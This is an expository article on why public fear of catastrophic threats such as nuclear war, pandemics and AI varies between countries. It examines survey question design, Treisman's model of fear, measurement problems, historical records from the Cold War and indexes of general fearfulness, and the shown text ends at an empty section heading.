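# How public fear of catastrophic threats varies between countries, and why

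## What it means for one country to be more afraid than another

Public fear of large-scale dangers varies widely between countries. In 1986, 49 percent of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least even, compared with 18 percent of West Germans. Americans were more pessimistic even though West Germany had Warsaw Pact armies on its border and the United States had an ocean on either side. Daniel Treisman's *The Geography of Fear* (2011) shows gaps of similar size for dangers as different as epidemics and medical errors. Such gaps are hard to explain, partly because "more afraid" can mean several things.

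A catastrophic threat is a danger that could kill or ruin a large share of a population, such as nuclear war, a severe pandemic or loss of control over advanced AI. An existential risk is a narrower category that covers only human extinction or the permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Someone can be very afraid of nuclear war without believing that it would end the species, so survey questions about catastrophic threats and existential risks are not interchangeable. Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, so the term covers different systems in surveys taken a few years apart.

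### Likelihood, severity, worry and priority

Perceived likelihood is how probable people say an event is, whether or not it worries them. Gallup's 1986 question measured only this. Expected severity is how bad people think the event would be if it happened. Worry is the unpleasant feeling they report when asked about the danger, and priority is how high they rank it among the problems that need attention.

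Pollsters can ask about these separately. YouGov (2025) asked people in five European countries and the United States how likely a new world war was and what it would be like; between 68 and 76 percent expected it to involve nuclear weapons. People who thought the war unlikely could still have given that second answer. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index*, which polls about 1,000 people per country on 32 risks, combines five measures: overall risk, potential damage, whether the danger is growing, how soon it might arrive and how prepared people feel. Kekst CNC's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) lists eight possible answers to the question on timing, from the next few months to never. None of the five is a question about worry, so a country could score high on the index even if its people are not worried.

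Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, found only a weak correlation between perceived risk and worry, even when both questions concerned the same hazard. He argued that questions about risk call for an intellectual judgment and questions about worry call for a report of emotion. *Determinants of priority for risk reduction* found a closer link. Among 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 non-experts who answered online, worry depended largely on probability judgments, and differences in worry largely explained how much people wanted something done. The samples were small and did not represent any country, and "perceived risk" is a vaguer question than "probability", so the two results may not conflict. For comparisons between countries, it seems safer to start from Sjöberg's result and not to infer a difference in worry from a difference in perceived likelihood.

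Priority is a ranking, so a danger can fall down the list because a recession has begun, even if people fear it as much as before.

### Treisman's model of fear

Treisman offers a simple model of how these quantities combine. It summarises psychological research but comes from a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, so it is best treated as a list of possible explanations to investigate. In the model, the fear a person feels when thinking of an unpleasant future event depends on five inputs.

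- Subjective probability: the person's own estimate of the chance that the event happens. Personal experience weighs more in it than second-hand information, and people who are already frightened tend to estimate higher.
- Expected harm: how bad the event would be for that person, in their own judgment. A vivid description makes it seem worse.
- Mood: the person's general state at the time. A bad mood raises the probability estimate, and mood also affects directly how strongly the person reacts.
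- Beliefs and values: whatever the person has absorbed from family, church, school, politics and the media. These shape both the probability and the harm.
- The immediate emotional reaction: a fast alarm that the image of the event sets off before any conscious thought, by way of the amygdala, a part of the brain that processes fear. Conscious thought can then dampen the alarm or amplify it.

A further element, which Treisman calls arousal, converts the inputs into fear. Two people can judge a danger identically and still fear it to different degrees. People fear a danger more when it seems imminent or unfamiliar, or when they feel little control over it. They also learn from their culture to react strongly to some dangers and weakly to others.

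*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) reviews a good deal of evidence against an economist's likely first guess, that fear equals probability times harm. In one group of experiments, participants were told the probability of a painful electric shock, then waited through a countdown to it. Their heart rate and skin conductance rose with the strength of the expected shock, but the probability made no difference unless it was zero. The proposed reason is that people react to a mental picture of the outcome, which is much the same whether the outcome is likely or unlikely. The vividness of the picture matters a lot. In another study in the review, people would pay more for flight insurance against death from terrorism than for insurance against death from all causes, including terrorism.

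These experiments tested individuals with fairly small stakes, so applying the results to whole nations and nuclear war is a guess. If the guess is right, two publics might worry about equally even if their estimates of the chance of nuclear war differ severalfold, or worry very differently even if their estimates are the same.

People in two countries can consider a threat equally likely but differ in how much it worries them. In a hypothetical example, the average respondent in both country A and country B puts the chance of nuclear war in the next ten years at 20 percent, but 60 percent of people in A say the prospect worries them, compared with 30 percent in B. A poll that asked only about likelihood would find no difference between the two countries.

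Suppose the pollster also asks whether such a war would reach the respondent's own town. In both countries, 70 percent of those who say yes are worried, as are 20 percent of those who say no. If 80 percent say yes in A and 20 percent in B, the share of worried people is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60 percent in A and 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 30 percent in B. The whole 30-point gap comes from the difference in expected harm.

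But the same totals could also arise if half the people in each country said yes. In A, 85 percent of them might be worried, along with 35 percent of the rest; in B, the figures might be 45 and 15 percent. The totals are still 60 and 30 percent, but this time the two publics agree about the harm as well as the probability. They differ in how strongly they react, or in how willing they are to report their reaction. Treisman found a roughly similar real example in 2005, when Cypriots and Slovaks exaggerated the likelihood of misfortunes to about the same degree but Cypriots were considerably more afraid.

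### What the three explanations predict

Proximity is nearness to a threat in distance, time, personal experience or involvement with those who cause it. It enters the model at several points, most directly through the immediate reaction and the subjective probability. *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006) argues that recent personal experience strongly influences how people evaluate a risk, and that its absence helps explain why climate change had alarmed so few people. Experience also seems to do more than raise the estimated odds. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, people who have been through a flood or an earthquake, or know someone who has, are more likely to buy insurance, even after allowing for how likely they think another disaster is.

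If proximity and recent experience raise fear, it should be highest in the countries nearest to the danger and fall with distance, and countries with a recent war or outbreak should be more afraid than similar countries without one. But habituation, the weakening of a reaction to a danger that people have lived with for a long time, would make the front-line country calmer. A researcher who cites proximity when the front line is frightened and habituation when it is calm can explain any result, so the explanation can't be tested. Researchers therefore need to predict beforehand how fear will change and when, for instance that it will jump when a threat first comes near and fade over the following years.

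The other complication is that a country can be near a threat in one sense and far from it in another. In 1986 the United States was far from the likely battlefield but as deeply involved as a country could be. Involvement might raise fear, because a nuclear power is a target, or lower it, because its citizens feel that their own government has some control over events. Distance and involvement therefore need separate tests.

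Foreign-source dependence is the extent to which a public learns of a threat from another country's media, experts or officials. It shapes people's beliefs about how likely the threat is and how much harm it would do. Since second-hand information tends to influence people less than experience does, the effect should be largest for dangers that nobody in the country has experienced. If this explanation is right, a dependent public should be about as alarmed as the country it gets its news from, whatever its own distance from the danger, and its fear should rise and fall after coverage in the source country does. Countries that share a source should have similar levels of fear. Dependence on a reassuring source should make people calmer, so a finding that dependent countries are more afraid on average would support the explanation only if their sources were alarming.

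Elite framing is how politicians, officials, scientists and business leaders describe a danger, and whether they agree about it. It also works through beliefs, and can change how much control people think anyone has over the danger. If framing matters, countries in similar positions should differ in fear when their elites describe the danger differently. Within a country, fear should be high among supporters of every party when elites agree that a danger is grave, and should divide along the same lines as the elites when they disagree. Again, it is hard to predict whether framing will raise or lower fear. Treisman notes that a government that controls television may suppress frightening news or spread fear of a foreign enemy, and that censorship meant to prevent panic can feed conspiracy theories.

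The last two explanations overlap, since foreign experts are elites too and domestic politicians often repeat what they have read in foreign sources. They are easiest to tell apart in countries where domestic leaders and foreign media disagree. If a country's leaders are calm but the foreign media its people follow are alarming, an alarmed public would be evidence for foreign-source dependence, and a calm public would be evidence for elite framing.

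### Rival explanations

The gap may have nothing to do with the particular threat, although all three explanations depend on such a connection. It may instead reflect general fearfulness, the tendency of a person or a population to report fear of many unrelated dangers. If country A is more afraid than country B of nuclear war, and also more afraid of burglary and bad food by about the same margin, then most of the gap can be explained without reference to missiles or newspapers.

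Response style, a tendency to answer questions of any kind in a certain way, differs between populations and can produce almost the same survey results as a difference in fear. People in one country may be readier to agree with an interviewer, or to pick "very worried" over "fairly worried". Translation can have a similar effect, since a stronger word for "afraid" can lower the count for every danger at once. Questions unrelated to fear help to separate response style from fear. If the same public also picks the extreme options when asked about its train service, response style is the more likely explanation. People may also not answer candidly. Kekst CNC advises caution with the Chinese results in the Munich index because of doubts about whether people there can freely express their views.

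Higher income could lower fear or raise it. Treisman points out that richer countries protect their citizens better and have happier, more optimistic people, which should lower fear. But he adds that people who don't have to worry about survival have time to dwell on nuclear war or global warming. For everyday harms such as severe weather, crime and unsafe food, Lloyd's Register Foundation's *34% of people worldwide worry about serious harm from severe weather* puts Mozambique, Guinea and Malawi at the top of its worry index and Sweden, Singapore and Uzbekistan at the bottom. Income could explain most of those positions, but not that of Uzbekistan, which isn't rich. The harms may well also be more common in the poorest countries, in which case the greater worry there is accurate.

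Awareness of a threat is often correlated with income, and differences in awareness can badly distort a comparison between countries. In the 2009 Pew survey that Treisman used, 66 percent of Pakistanis who had heard of swine flu were worried about exposure to it, but only 16 percent had heard of it, so about 11 percent of all respondents were worried. The 66 percent figure is the right one for studying how people react to a danger they know of, and the 11 percent figure for studying how much fear there is in the country.

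### Differences in level and differences in change

Two countries can differ in their level of fear at one time, or in how much that fear has risen or fallen between two dates. A factor that explains one difference may not explain the other. Distance from a border hardly changes, so it may explain a lasting gap in level, but it cannot by itself explain why fear falls sharply within a few years.

Public fear can fall sharply within a few years. According to the Gallup polls cited in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, the share of Americans who gave at least even odds of a world war within ten years fell from 52 percent at the end of 1983 to 29 percent in 1989. That 23-point drop compares with a 31-point gap between Americans and West Germans in 1986. Comparing an American poll from the start of that period with a German one from the end would therefore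 mix the change over time with the difference between the countries.

Two countries can also become more afraid at the same pace and keep the gap between them. Recent polls suggest something like this but don't establish it. In February 2026 Public First asked people in five Western countries about the chance of a world war within five years. To Vima (2026) reported that Americans, Canadians, the French and the British thought it more likely than not, a sharp rise since March 2025. That list leaves out Germany, which Politis' *Politico Poll* (2026) identifies as the fifth country. But in YouGov's 2025 survey, 45 percent of Americans thought a world war likely within five to ten years, and the figures for Germany and four other European countries were between 41 and 55 percent, far short of a 31-point gap. Gallup, YouGov and Public First each used a different time limit and a different threshold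 for "likely". To find out whether the German gap of 1986 has closed, pollsters would have to ask the old question again in both countries in the same month.

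## Choosing surveys and historical records

Few people who want to explain a national difference in fear can pay for a new survey in both countries. They mostly rely on existing polls designed for other purposes and, for earlier periods, on newspapers, films, government files and letters. These sources measure different things, so a careless choice can create a false difference between two countries or hide a real one.

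### Open and closed questions

Open questions, which people answer in their own words, measure salience, meaning how readily a danger comes to mind. Closed questions, which offer a list of answers, measure whether people take the danger seriously once someone has mentioned it. The distinction matters for nuclear war because a person can dread it and still not think of it when an interviewer asks about problems in general. *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions* (Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick, 1986) examines this case.

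A 1984 survey of more than a thousand Toronto school students asked them about their worries in two ways, first with an open question and then with a list. *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986) reports that when the students wrote down their three greatest worries, 51 percent mentioned war or peace, making it the most common answer. When they then rated nine possible worries, 63 percent called nuclear war very important, but it ranked second to the death of a parent. Whether war appears to be these students' chief worry therefore depends on which question is used.

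The choice between an open question and a list can matter even more for a danger that people have only recently heard of. In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. About 9 percent named AI. When YouGov offered Britons a list in 2023, about 17 percent picked AI or robots. Most people gave Rethink Priorities three answers but picked only about two from YouGov's list, which should have made YouGov's percentages lower. YouGov's figure was lower for climate change, at 38 percent against 58, but higher for AI. Perhaps people don't think of AI until they see it on a list, or perhaps they think of it but worry about looking silly. If they are embarrassed, 9 percent is an undercount of those who already hold the belief.

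Open answers also need sorting, and the sorting affects the totals. In the British survey, 42 percent named nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, but many others wrote only "war", and the two categories together came to 75 percent. If a coder in one country counted "war" as nuclear war and a coder in another did not, that alone could produce a large difference between the countries. Sorting is also expensive, which is why most surveys use mainly closed questions, according to Geer (1991) in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*. Rethink Priorities had a language model do the first sort and then checked the results by hand.

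When a survey allows only three answers, people may leave out dangers that also worry them. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, seemed the most likely to name AI, which surprised the researchers because the party's manifesto had not mentioned it. They suspected that Reform voters had an answer to spare because they were much less likely to name climate change. The limit could also distort comparisons between countries, since people who have just been through a flood and an epidemic may use up their answers on those and appear unconcerned about AI.

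The scope of the question also affects the answers. Since the 1930s, American pollsters have asked people to name the most important problem facing the country today, a wording that steers them away from global or future dangers. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, randomly gave 906 American adults one of four versions of the question. With the traditional wording, 1 percent named global warming or the environment and 49 percent named the economy or unemployment. When the question asked which future problem would be gravest for the world if nobody acted to prevent it, those figures were 25 and 10 percent. Mentions of war in general rose from 1 to 8 percent when "the country" was changed to "the world". No more than 3 percent named nuclear weapons in any version, though with just over 200 people in each group, that is only a handful of answers.

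So a low score on the traditional question is weak evidence that people are unafraid, but a high score is more informative. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported a poll in which 23 percent of American adults named fear of war and international unrest as the nation's most important problem, slightly more than named unemployment.

Researchers who choose a closed question must still decide whether to ask about likelihood, worry or priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in late May and early June. In it, 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. Since 25 percent thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, only about 2 percent did both. Roughly two-thirds of the people who ranked AI highly therefore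 did not think extinction likely, and presumably had jobs or something else in mind. The figures are rounded, so the overlap is uncertain, but the two groups clearly consisted mostly of different people.

The headline's "don't care" goes too far, since voters could pick only two priorities and may still fear a threat they left out. Neither question measured worry, so the poll cannot show how many voters were afraid. A newspaper that compared the 27 percent with the share of another country's public that ranks AI as a top issue would be comparing a belief with a ranking.

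A survey with room for both an open question and a list should ask the open question first, because a list makes everyone think of the danger. Yeager and colleagues asked both of their wordings in a telephone survey and analysed only the one each person heard first.

### Making the answers comparable

Small features of a questionnaire change the results even within one country. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) discusses, among other things, how "don't know" answers are treated and people's tendency to agree. Surveys in different countries also differ in language and in who can be reached.

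Beardslee treated numerical comparisons between English-speaking and other countries only as a source of hypotheses, because of translation problems and cultural differences. Having two translators work separately and then reconcile their versions will catch outright mistakes, but it won't help much if one language lacks a word as mild as "worried". Researchers can check for that problem by testing measurement invariance, which is whether a set of questions relates to the underlying fear in the same way in each country.

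The test needs several questions about the same fear, usually three or more. For each question, the model treats a person's answer as

answer = τ + λ × fear + error

Fear here is what the researcher wants to measure but cannot observe directly. The loading, λ, is how much the answer changes when fear rises by one unit, and the intercept, τ, is the expected answer from someone whose fear is zero. If the loadings are equal in two countries, a researcher can compare relationships, such as whether fear falls with distance from a border. Comparing average levels of fear requires equal intercepts too.

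Suppose a survey asks people in countries A and B how often they think about nuclear war, how worried they are about it and how much it affects their plans, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Average fear is the same in both countries. In A the average answer to each question is 4, but in B the averages are 4, 2.5 and 4, because B's translator chose a stronger word for "worried" that people were more reluctant to apply to themselves. Since only the worry question differs, the researcher can drop it, or let its intercept differ between the countries, and base the comparison on the other two. A pollster who had asked only about worry would have wrongly concluded that people in B were less afraid. Researchers can't test for this problem in single-question polls, which are common in this field.

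The test also can't detect a difference that shifts all the answers equally, so response style needs a separate remedy. If people in B choose lower numbers out of habit, their averages might be 2.5 on all three questions, just as they might be if people there were less afraid.

An anchoring vignette is a short description of an imaginary person whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. It might read, "Maria thinks about nuclear war when it is in the news and forgets it within the hour." Since everyone rates the same Maria, if people in country A tend to call her fairly worried and people in country B slightly worried, they are using the scale differently. The researcher then records where each respondent stands relative to Maria. For example, a woman in country A and a man in country B might both call themselves fairly worried. If she also rates Maria fairly worried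 but he rates Maria slightly worried, he is the more worried of the two, because he places himself above Maria and she places herself level with Maria.

This works only if people everywhere picture Maria in the same way and judge her by the standard they apply to themselves. The second assumption is doubtful for fear, since someone may readily see fear in Maria but be ashamed to admit their own, and vignettes wouldn't remove that bias. American women sometimes reported more nuclear anxiety than men, and *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) suggests this may be because they found it more acceptable to reveal their feelings.

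"Don't know" answers are easier to handle. Verasight's *Nuclear war within three years seems unlikely to half of Americans* reports an October 2024 poll of 1,000 US adults in which 32 percent thought a nuclear war within three years likely or very likely, 50 percent thought it unlikely and 19 percent said they didn't know. Leaving out the last group raises the share who expected war to 39 percent. A poll in another country where people held the same views might therefore find 39 percent if it offered no "don't know" option and the undecided split like everyone else. Researchers can avoid this problem by offering the option in both countries and reporting the share with and without the "don't know" answers. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), drawing on a standard work on attitude surveys by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, recommends the option for pollsters who want informed opinion. It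 suits questions about likelihood better than questions about worry, because people can fear a war without having any idea of the odds.

Online panels miss people without reliable internet access, who in many countries are disproportionately poor or rural. Pollsters usually try to compensate by giving more weight to each respondent from an underrepresented group. Rethink Priorities weighted its online sample by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote. But if a village teacher is online and the farmers around her are not, giving her answers more weight does not show what the farmers think.

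A better remedy is to recruit people at home and give them what they need to take part. For the experiment with four wordings, Yeager and colleagues used a panel whose recruiters had visited randomly chosen American homes and offered a free laptop, and internet access if the household had none. The overall response rate was 39 percent. In another experiment they used an ordinary commercial panel, and only 2.1 percent of the 164,091 members who received an invitation completed the survey.

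The two panels nevertheless produced similar results. Asked the traditional question, 49 percent of one panel and 51 percent of the other named the economy or unemployment. Asked about the world's future, 25 and 21 percent named global warming or the environment. A volunteer panel can evidently do well on some questions in a country where most people are online. There is less reason to trust one in a country where a large part of the population is offline, and comparing such a country with Sweden may mean comparing its city dwellers with all Swedes.

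### What historical records can show

Polls are scarce for many countries and periods, so historians have to infer fear from what people published, filed or did. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how Americans lost interest in nuclear weapons after 1963. Some polls exist from the same years, which makes the study a useful test of such evidence.

Most American records from before 1963 suggest a frightened country. President Kennedy urged a national shelter programme on television in 1961, and after many panicked requests the government distributed 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet. Large audiences saw *On the Beach*, a film in which the last Australians choose suicide over death from radioactivity. In 1960 thousands attended a rally in New York organised by SANE, the largest group campaigning against nuclear tests.

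In September 1963 the Senate ratified a treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests, and much of this activity soon stopped. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded the next spring when only 25 turned up. Magazines published far fewer articles on nuclear weapons. The share of Americans who told pollsters that war, especially nuclear war, was the country's most pressing problem fell from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent in 1965, and the issue then disappeared from the list.

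The United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it, and both superpowers kept improving their missiles. One popular explanation for the public's calm was "psychic numbing", the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's term for people deadening their feelings about a danger too terrible to face. Boyer found this explanation suggestive but incomplete. The prospect of annihilation was there throughout, so it can't explain why Americans' anxiety in 1961 had given way to apathy by 1965.

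Boyer attributes the decline in fear of nuclear war to several changes. Arms treaties gave an appearance of progress. Nuclear tests moved underground and dropped out of the news, and the danger came to seem abstract. Officials promoted nuclear power so enthusiastically that the atom acquired a friendlier image. Nuclear strategy became the business of a small group of specialists whose reasoning few outsiders could follow. Boyer also concedes that the decline in fear was partly rational, because relations between the superpowers had improved. People could reasonably think war was becoming less likely even while the harm it would do was increasing.

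The records are less clear about whether fear declined. Several of Boyer's witnesses to apathy were disappointed by it, including two editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the longtime campaigner Norman Cousins. They were well placed to see that the movement had collapsed, but not to know how afraid other people were. Boyer himself notes that when a power failure blacked out the Northeast in November 1965, many people assumed that a nuclear war had started. The fall from 64 to 16 percent is also a fall in the priority people gave to war, which civil rights and other problems may have pushed down the list.

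Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies and found that ordinary Americans' beliefs about nuclear war had changed very little since 1945. They thought it fairly unlikely and imagined almost total destruction. The one major change was that the share who rated their own chances of survival as poor had risen from about 40 percent in the 1950s to about 70 percent. Fiske and Boyer could both be right despite the apparent contradiction, because Boyer mostly traced attention and activism, which can fade while the beliefs that Fiske mostly traced stay the same.

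Repeated polls asking how likely people think a threat is provide a better check on public fear than more press clippings. Mueller's *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* reports that pollsters had asked Americans some 200 times since 1944 whether they expected a world war, and that expectations fluctuated along with measures of Cold War activity. The questions varied in wording and time limit, so even these polls need to be compared with care.

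Press coverage shows what people could have read and when, which helps test whether fear follows the news, but it doesn't show how readers reacted. Films have the same limitation, since a large audience may come for many reasons. In a master's thesis, Powell examined the last months of 1983, when the television film *The Day After* and the first warnings of a "nuclear winter" received enormous attention. Americans seem to have considered nuclear war no more imminent afterwards than before.

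Government files mostly show what officials believed about the public. In December 1959 the head of American civil defence told the cabinet that *On the Beach* was harmful because it made people feel hopeless. His complaint shows that the administration feared a reaction, but we would need an opinion poll to show that one took place. Similarly, the figure of 35 million booklets shows how many the government handed out, not how many people wanted one. The requests that came before the booklets are better evidence, but only about the people who made them.

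Letters and protests come from a small and unusual part of the public. By Fiske's account, 77 percent of Americans supported a freeze on nuclear arms by both superpowers, but most people never wrote to a politician, joined or funded a campaign, or signed a petition. She adds that there was no evidence that people expected such actions to have any effect. Whether people protest therefore depends on their hope of having an effect as well as their fear, and on whether the police allow it. A lack of protest in a capital city may mean that people are unafraid, that they are resigned, or that demonstrating there is dangerous. Fiske also cautions that the vivid images of nuclear catastrophe reported by artists and therapy patients may be exceptional.

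Historical records are therefore more useful for dating changes within a country than for ranking countries by fear. If newspapers, campaign groups and letter writers all stop discussing a threat in the same year, something has probably changed. But a country whose archives hold twice as many letters about nuclear war as another's may just have better archives.

### Young people in the 1980s

In the early 1980s, researchers in several countries surveyed young people about nuclear war. Beardslee's review of the results gives a good idea of how far similar-looking figures can be compared.

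| Country | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16,662 to 18,924 final-year school students each year, 1976 to 1982 | Boys who often worried about nuclear war rose from 7 to 31 percent |
| United States (California) | 913 students aged 11 to 19, in 1983 | 58 percent worried about nuclear war, which ranked third of 20 worries |
| Canada (Toronto) | Over 1,000 students in six schools, in 1984 | 51 percent put war or peace among their three greatest worries |
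| Finland | 6,851 people aged 12 to 18, by post | 81 percent put war among their three main fears |
| Sweden | 917 people aged 13 to 15 | 42 percent called nuclear war their greatest worry |
| Britain | A representative sample aged 15 to 18, in 1983 | 52 percent thought nuclear war quite or extremely likely in their lifetimes |
| New Zealand | 876 secondary school students | 50 percent expected more armaments or a world war |
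| Soviet Union | 293 children at two youth camps, in 1983 | Almost 90 percent found the prospect of nuclear war disturbing or very disturbing |

The percentages in the column can't be ranked, because some are about likelihood and others about worry. The Finnish and Toronto surveys are the closest match, because the Canadian researchers sorted their open answers into the Finnish team's categories. The 30-point gap between them is still hard to interpret. The Finnish team used standard sampling methods and asked about fears, while the Canadian team surveyed students in a single city, many of them immigrants, and asked about worries.

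Sweden and California can also be compared, since the Swedish questionnaire was adapted from the Californian one. Nuclear war was the top worry in Sweden and only third in California, but 26 percent of the Swedes expected a nuclear war in their lifetimes, compared with more than half of the Californians. The Soviet and American children differed in a similar way. Nuclear war was the Soviet children's greatest worry, but 75 percent of them felt positive about the chance of preventing one, compared with 25 percent of the Americans. Ranking these countries by fear would probably have put the Americans first in both comparisons if the measure was likelihood, but second if it was worry.

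Both results are uncertain. The Swedes were younger on average, and in Toronto the students who felt fear every day tended to be younger than the rest, so the Swedish result may partly reflect age. One of the Soviet camps was for children selected as outstanding, and nearly all the Soviet children had taken part in official peace education, so their optimism may have been taught.

A questionnaire can also influence answers by revealing its purpose. Beardslee and John Mack had begun this line of research by surveying 1,143 American students, who could easily tell what the researchers were interested in because every question was about nuclear matters. The New Zealand survey had the same weakness. In Finland the questions were part of a 108-item survey mostly about health and everyday life, which makes it more striking that 81 percent of respondents mentioned war unprompted.

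The strongest evidence in the table is about change within one country. In the yearly American survey, students from about 130 schools answered the same question for seven years, so differences in wording or sampling are unlikely to explain the fourfold rise in frequent worry among boys. The survey also helped correct a conclusion that the psychiatrist Robert Coles drew from long interviews with children, that deep concern was largely confined to upper-class families active in the anti-nuclear movement. He did not explain how he had chosen the children. In the 1982 survey, students who weren't planning to go to college were more pessimistic than those who were. About 46 percent of black students, compared with 34 percent of white students, agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be everyone's fate in their lifetimes.

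Later research has done little to make such comparisons easier. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, searched two large databases for studies published since 1987 and found 256 suitable articles. The articles' 483 authors worked in many different fields, and 84 percent had published only one of the articles. The articles appeared in 145 journals, 95 of which had published only one. Most date from around the end of the Cold War or from 2020 onwards, so there is little to compare from the two decades in between.

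Only 22 percent of the articles used samples that represented the general population. Most participants were in the United States, followed by Britain, Australia, Canada and Germany, and very few studies covered countries such as Russia, China or Brazil. Researchers also tended to write their own questions. Only 22 articles measured beliefs with a validated scale, and only eight measured feelings with one, so there is even less validated data for comparing worry than for comparing perceived likelihood.

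Kause and colleagues looked only at peer-reviewed articles in English and left out raw opinion polls. That omission matters here because some polling organisations have asked people in many countries the same question at about the same time. Their questions are often crude, but for comparing countries they are usually more useful than a better questionnaire answered only by students in one country.

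## Separating fear of one threat from a general tendency to worry

International polls often ask about several dangers, so their results can help show how much of a country's fear of world war is specific to that threat and how much is a general tendency to worry. Researchers should check this before looking for causes in the country's newspapers, politics or distance from the likely battlefield, because little of the fear may be specific to war.

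### How fears go together

Treisman looked for this general fearfulness in six surveys. Three came from Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion poll.

| Survey | Countries | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Eurobarometer 2000 and 2002 | The 15 EU members | Afraid or not afraid of each of ten dangers, including world war, nuclear conflict, a nuclear accident, terrorism, organised crime and epidemics |
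| Eurobarometer 2005 | The 25 EU members | How worried about mad cow disease, genetically modified food, putting on weight, new viruses and medical errors |
| Asia Europe Survey 2001 | Nine European, nine Asian | How worried about work, health, family, neighbourhood, country, the world situation and national problems such as crime |
| Pew 2006 | 15 worldwide | How worried about bird flu and global warming |
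| Pew 2009 | 25 worldwide | How worried about exposure to swine flu |

The same few countries ranked near the top for fear of almost every danger. In 2000, 76 percent of Portuguese respondents feared a world war and 87 percent feared epidemics, compared with 25 and 42 percent of Dutch respondents. In 2005, 52 percent of the Portuguese and 20 percent of the Dutch were worried about a serious medical error. More than 80 percent of Greeks feared the spread of weapons of mass destruction, genetically modified food and new viruses, while fewer than half of Finns feared any of the three. Asian countries varied as much as European ones. In the 2001 survey, an average of 89 percent of Filipinos worried about each of six main items, compared with 43 percent of Singaporeans.

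Countries that were more afraid of world war also tended to be more afraid of epidemics (the correlation was 0.83, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation). Fear of world war had a similar correlation with worry about one's own family (0.81), although only nine countries had data on both. Fear of putting on weight was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.07 with fear of world war. The pattern also held among individuals in the same country. The odds of fearing a world war (the number who feared it divided by the number who did not) were 5.5 times as high among people who feared epidemics as among those who did not.

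Treisman built an index of fearfulness from each of the first four surveys, but not from the Pew surveys, which had too few questions. Each index was based on the first principal component, the weighted sum of the answers that captures as much as possible of the variation between respondents. In the Eurobarometer surveys it captured between 51 and 72 percent. He standardized the scores and then estimated an average for each country, adjusting for age, sex, marriage, education and employment. For the European scores, he also adjusted for the time of the interview and whether anyone else was present. People interviewed in the evening reported less fear than those interviewed in the morning, and Treisman suggested that some had been drinking. For an unmarried, employed man of 30 with 12 years of education, interviewed alone in the morning, the estimated scores for 2000 ranged from −0.75 in Finland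 to 0.85 in Portugal.

The country scores for 2000 and 2002 correlated at 0.95, so the ranking was stable over a short period when the questions stayed the same. The scores for 2000 and 2005 correlated at only 0.39. Portugal fell from first of 15 countries to about tenth of 25, and Italy rose from tenth to first. The 2000 index was mostly about war and violence and the 2005 index mostly about food and medicine, so a country's fear of one set of dangers seems to be a rather poor guide to its fear of another.

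### Danger and pessimism

Treisman tested whether Greeks are more afraid than Finns because they face greater risks, by comparing fear with a measure of the actual risk for four dangers. Fear of terrorism had a correlation of 0.16 with deaths and injuries from terrorism when he left out Northern Ireland. The correlation was 0.33 for medical errors, and there was no relationship for mad cow disease.

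In 2009, people tended to worry more about swine flu in countries with lower infection rates (a correlation of −0.58). Of those who had heard of the disease, 60 percent of Asians were worried, compared with 36 percent of western Europeans, although Asia had reported almost no cases and Europe thousands. In Russia and Indonesia, which had no reported cases, 77 percent were worried. This may be partly because the case counts stopped in mid-May, a month before the poll, and because countries with better laboratories would have found more of their cases. People in Russia could also reasonably worry about a virus that had not yet arrived.

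Pessimism predicted fear much better than danger did. Treisman used the actual risk of terrorism, crime, car crashes and medical errors in each country to predict how many people there would think each one likely. He treated any excess over that prediction as pessimism. Some countries lacked data, so the index for his main result used only terrorism and medical errors. That index accounted for about two thirds of the variation in fearfulness in Europe in 2005.

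That figure probably overstates how much pessimism explains. Worry about medical errors was one of the fear index's five components, and the perceived likelihood of medical errors was one of the pessimism index's two, so the indexes would overlap to some extent anyway. The same people also answered both sets of questions, so anyone inclined to choose the higher options would score high on both. Fear can also raise people's estimates of probability, not just result from them. The result is about food and medicine, so it may not apply to nuclear war.

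Hohl and Gaskell (2008), in *European Public Perceptions of Food Risk*, analysed the same 2005 survey differently, averaging people's worry about 14 food risks on a scale from 1 to 4. Greece, Cyprus and Italy scored 3.0, while Sweden and the Netherlands scored 2.3. Respondents also rated how likely they were to suffer seven misfortunes, only one of which concerned food. These ratings accounted for about half of the variation in worry between countries. This supports the idea of a general tendency to worry, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the respondents were the same.

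Only 9 percent of the variation in food worry was between countries. The rest was between people in the same country, so nationality is a poor guide to how worried someone is. Hohl and Gaskell also analysed answers to an open question in seven countries, and found that equally worried publics could worry about different things. Greece and Italy both scored 3.0, but Greeks wrote about profit-seeking sellers and weak state controls, and Italians about heart attacks, tumours and indigestion. A general tendency to worry may explain the equal scores, but not the different answers.

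### Willingness to admit fear

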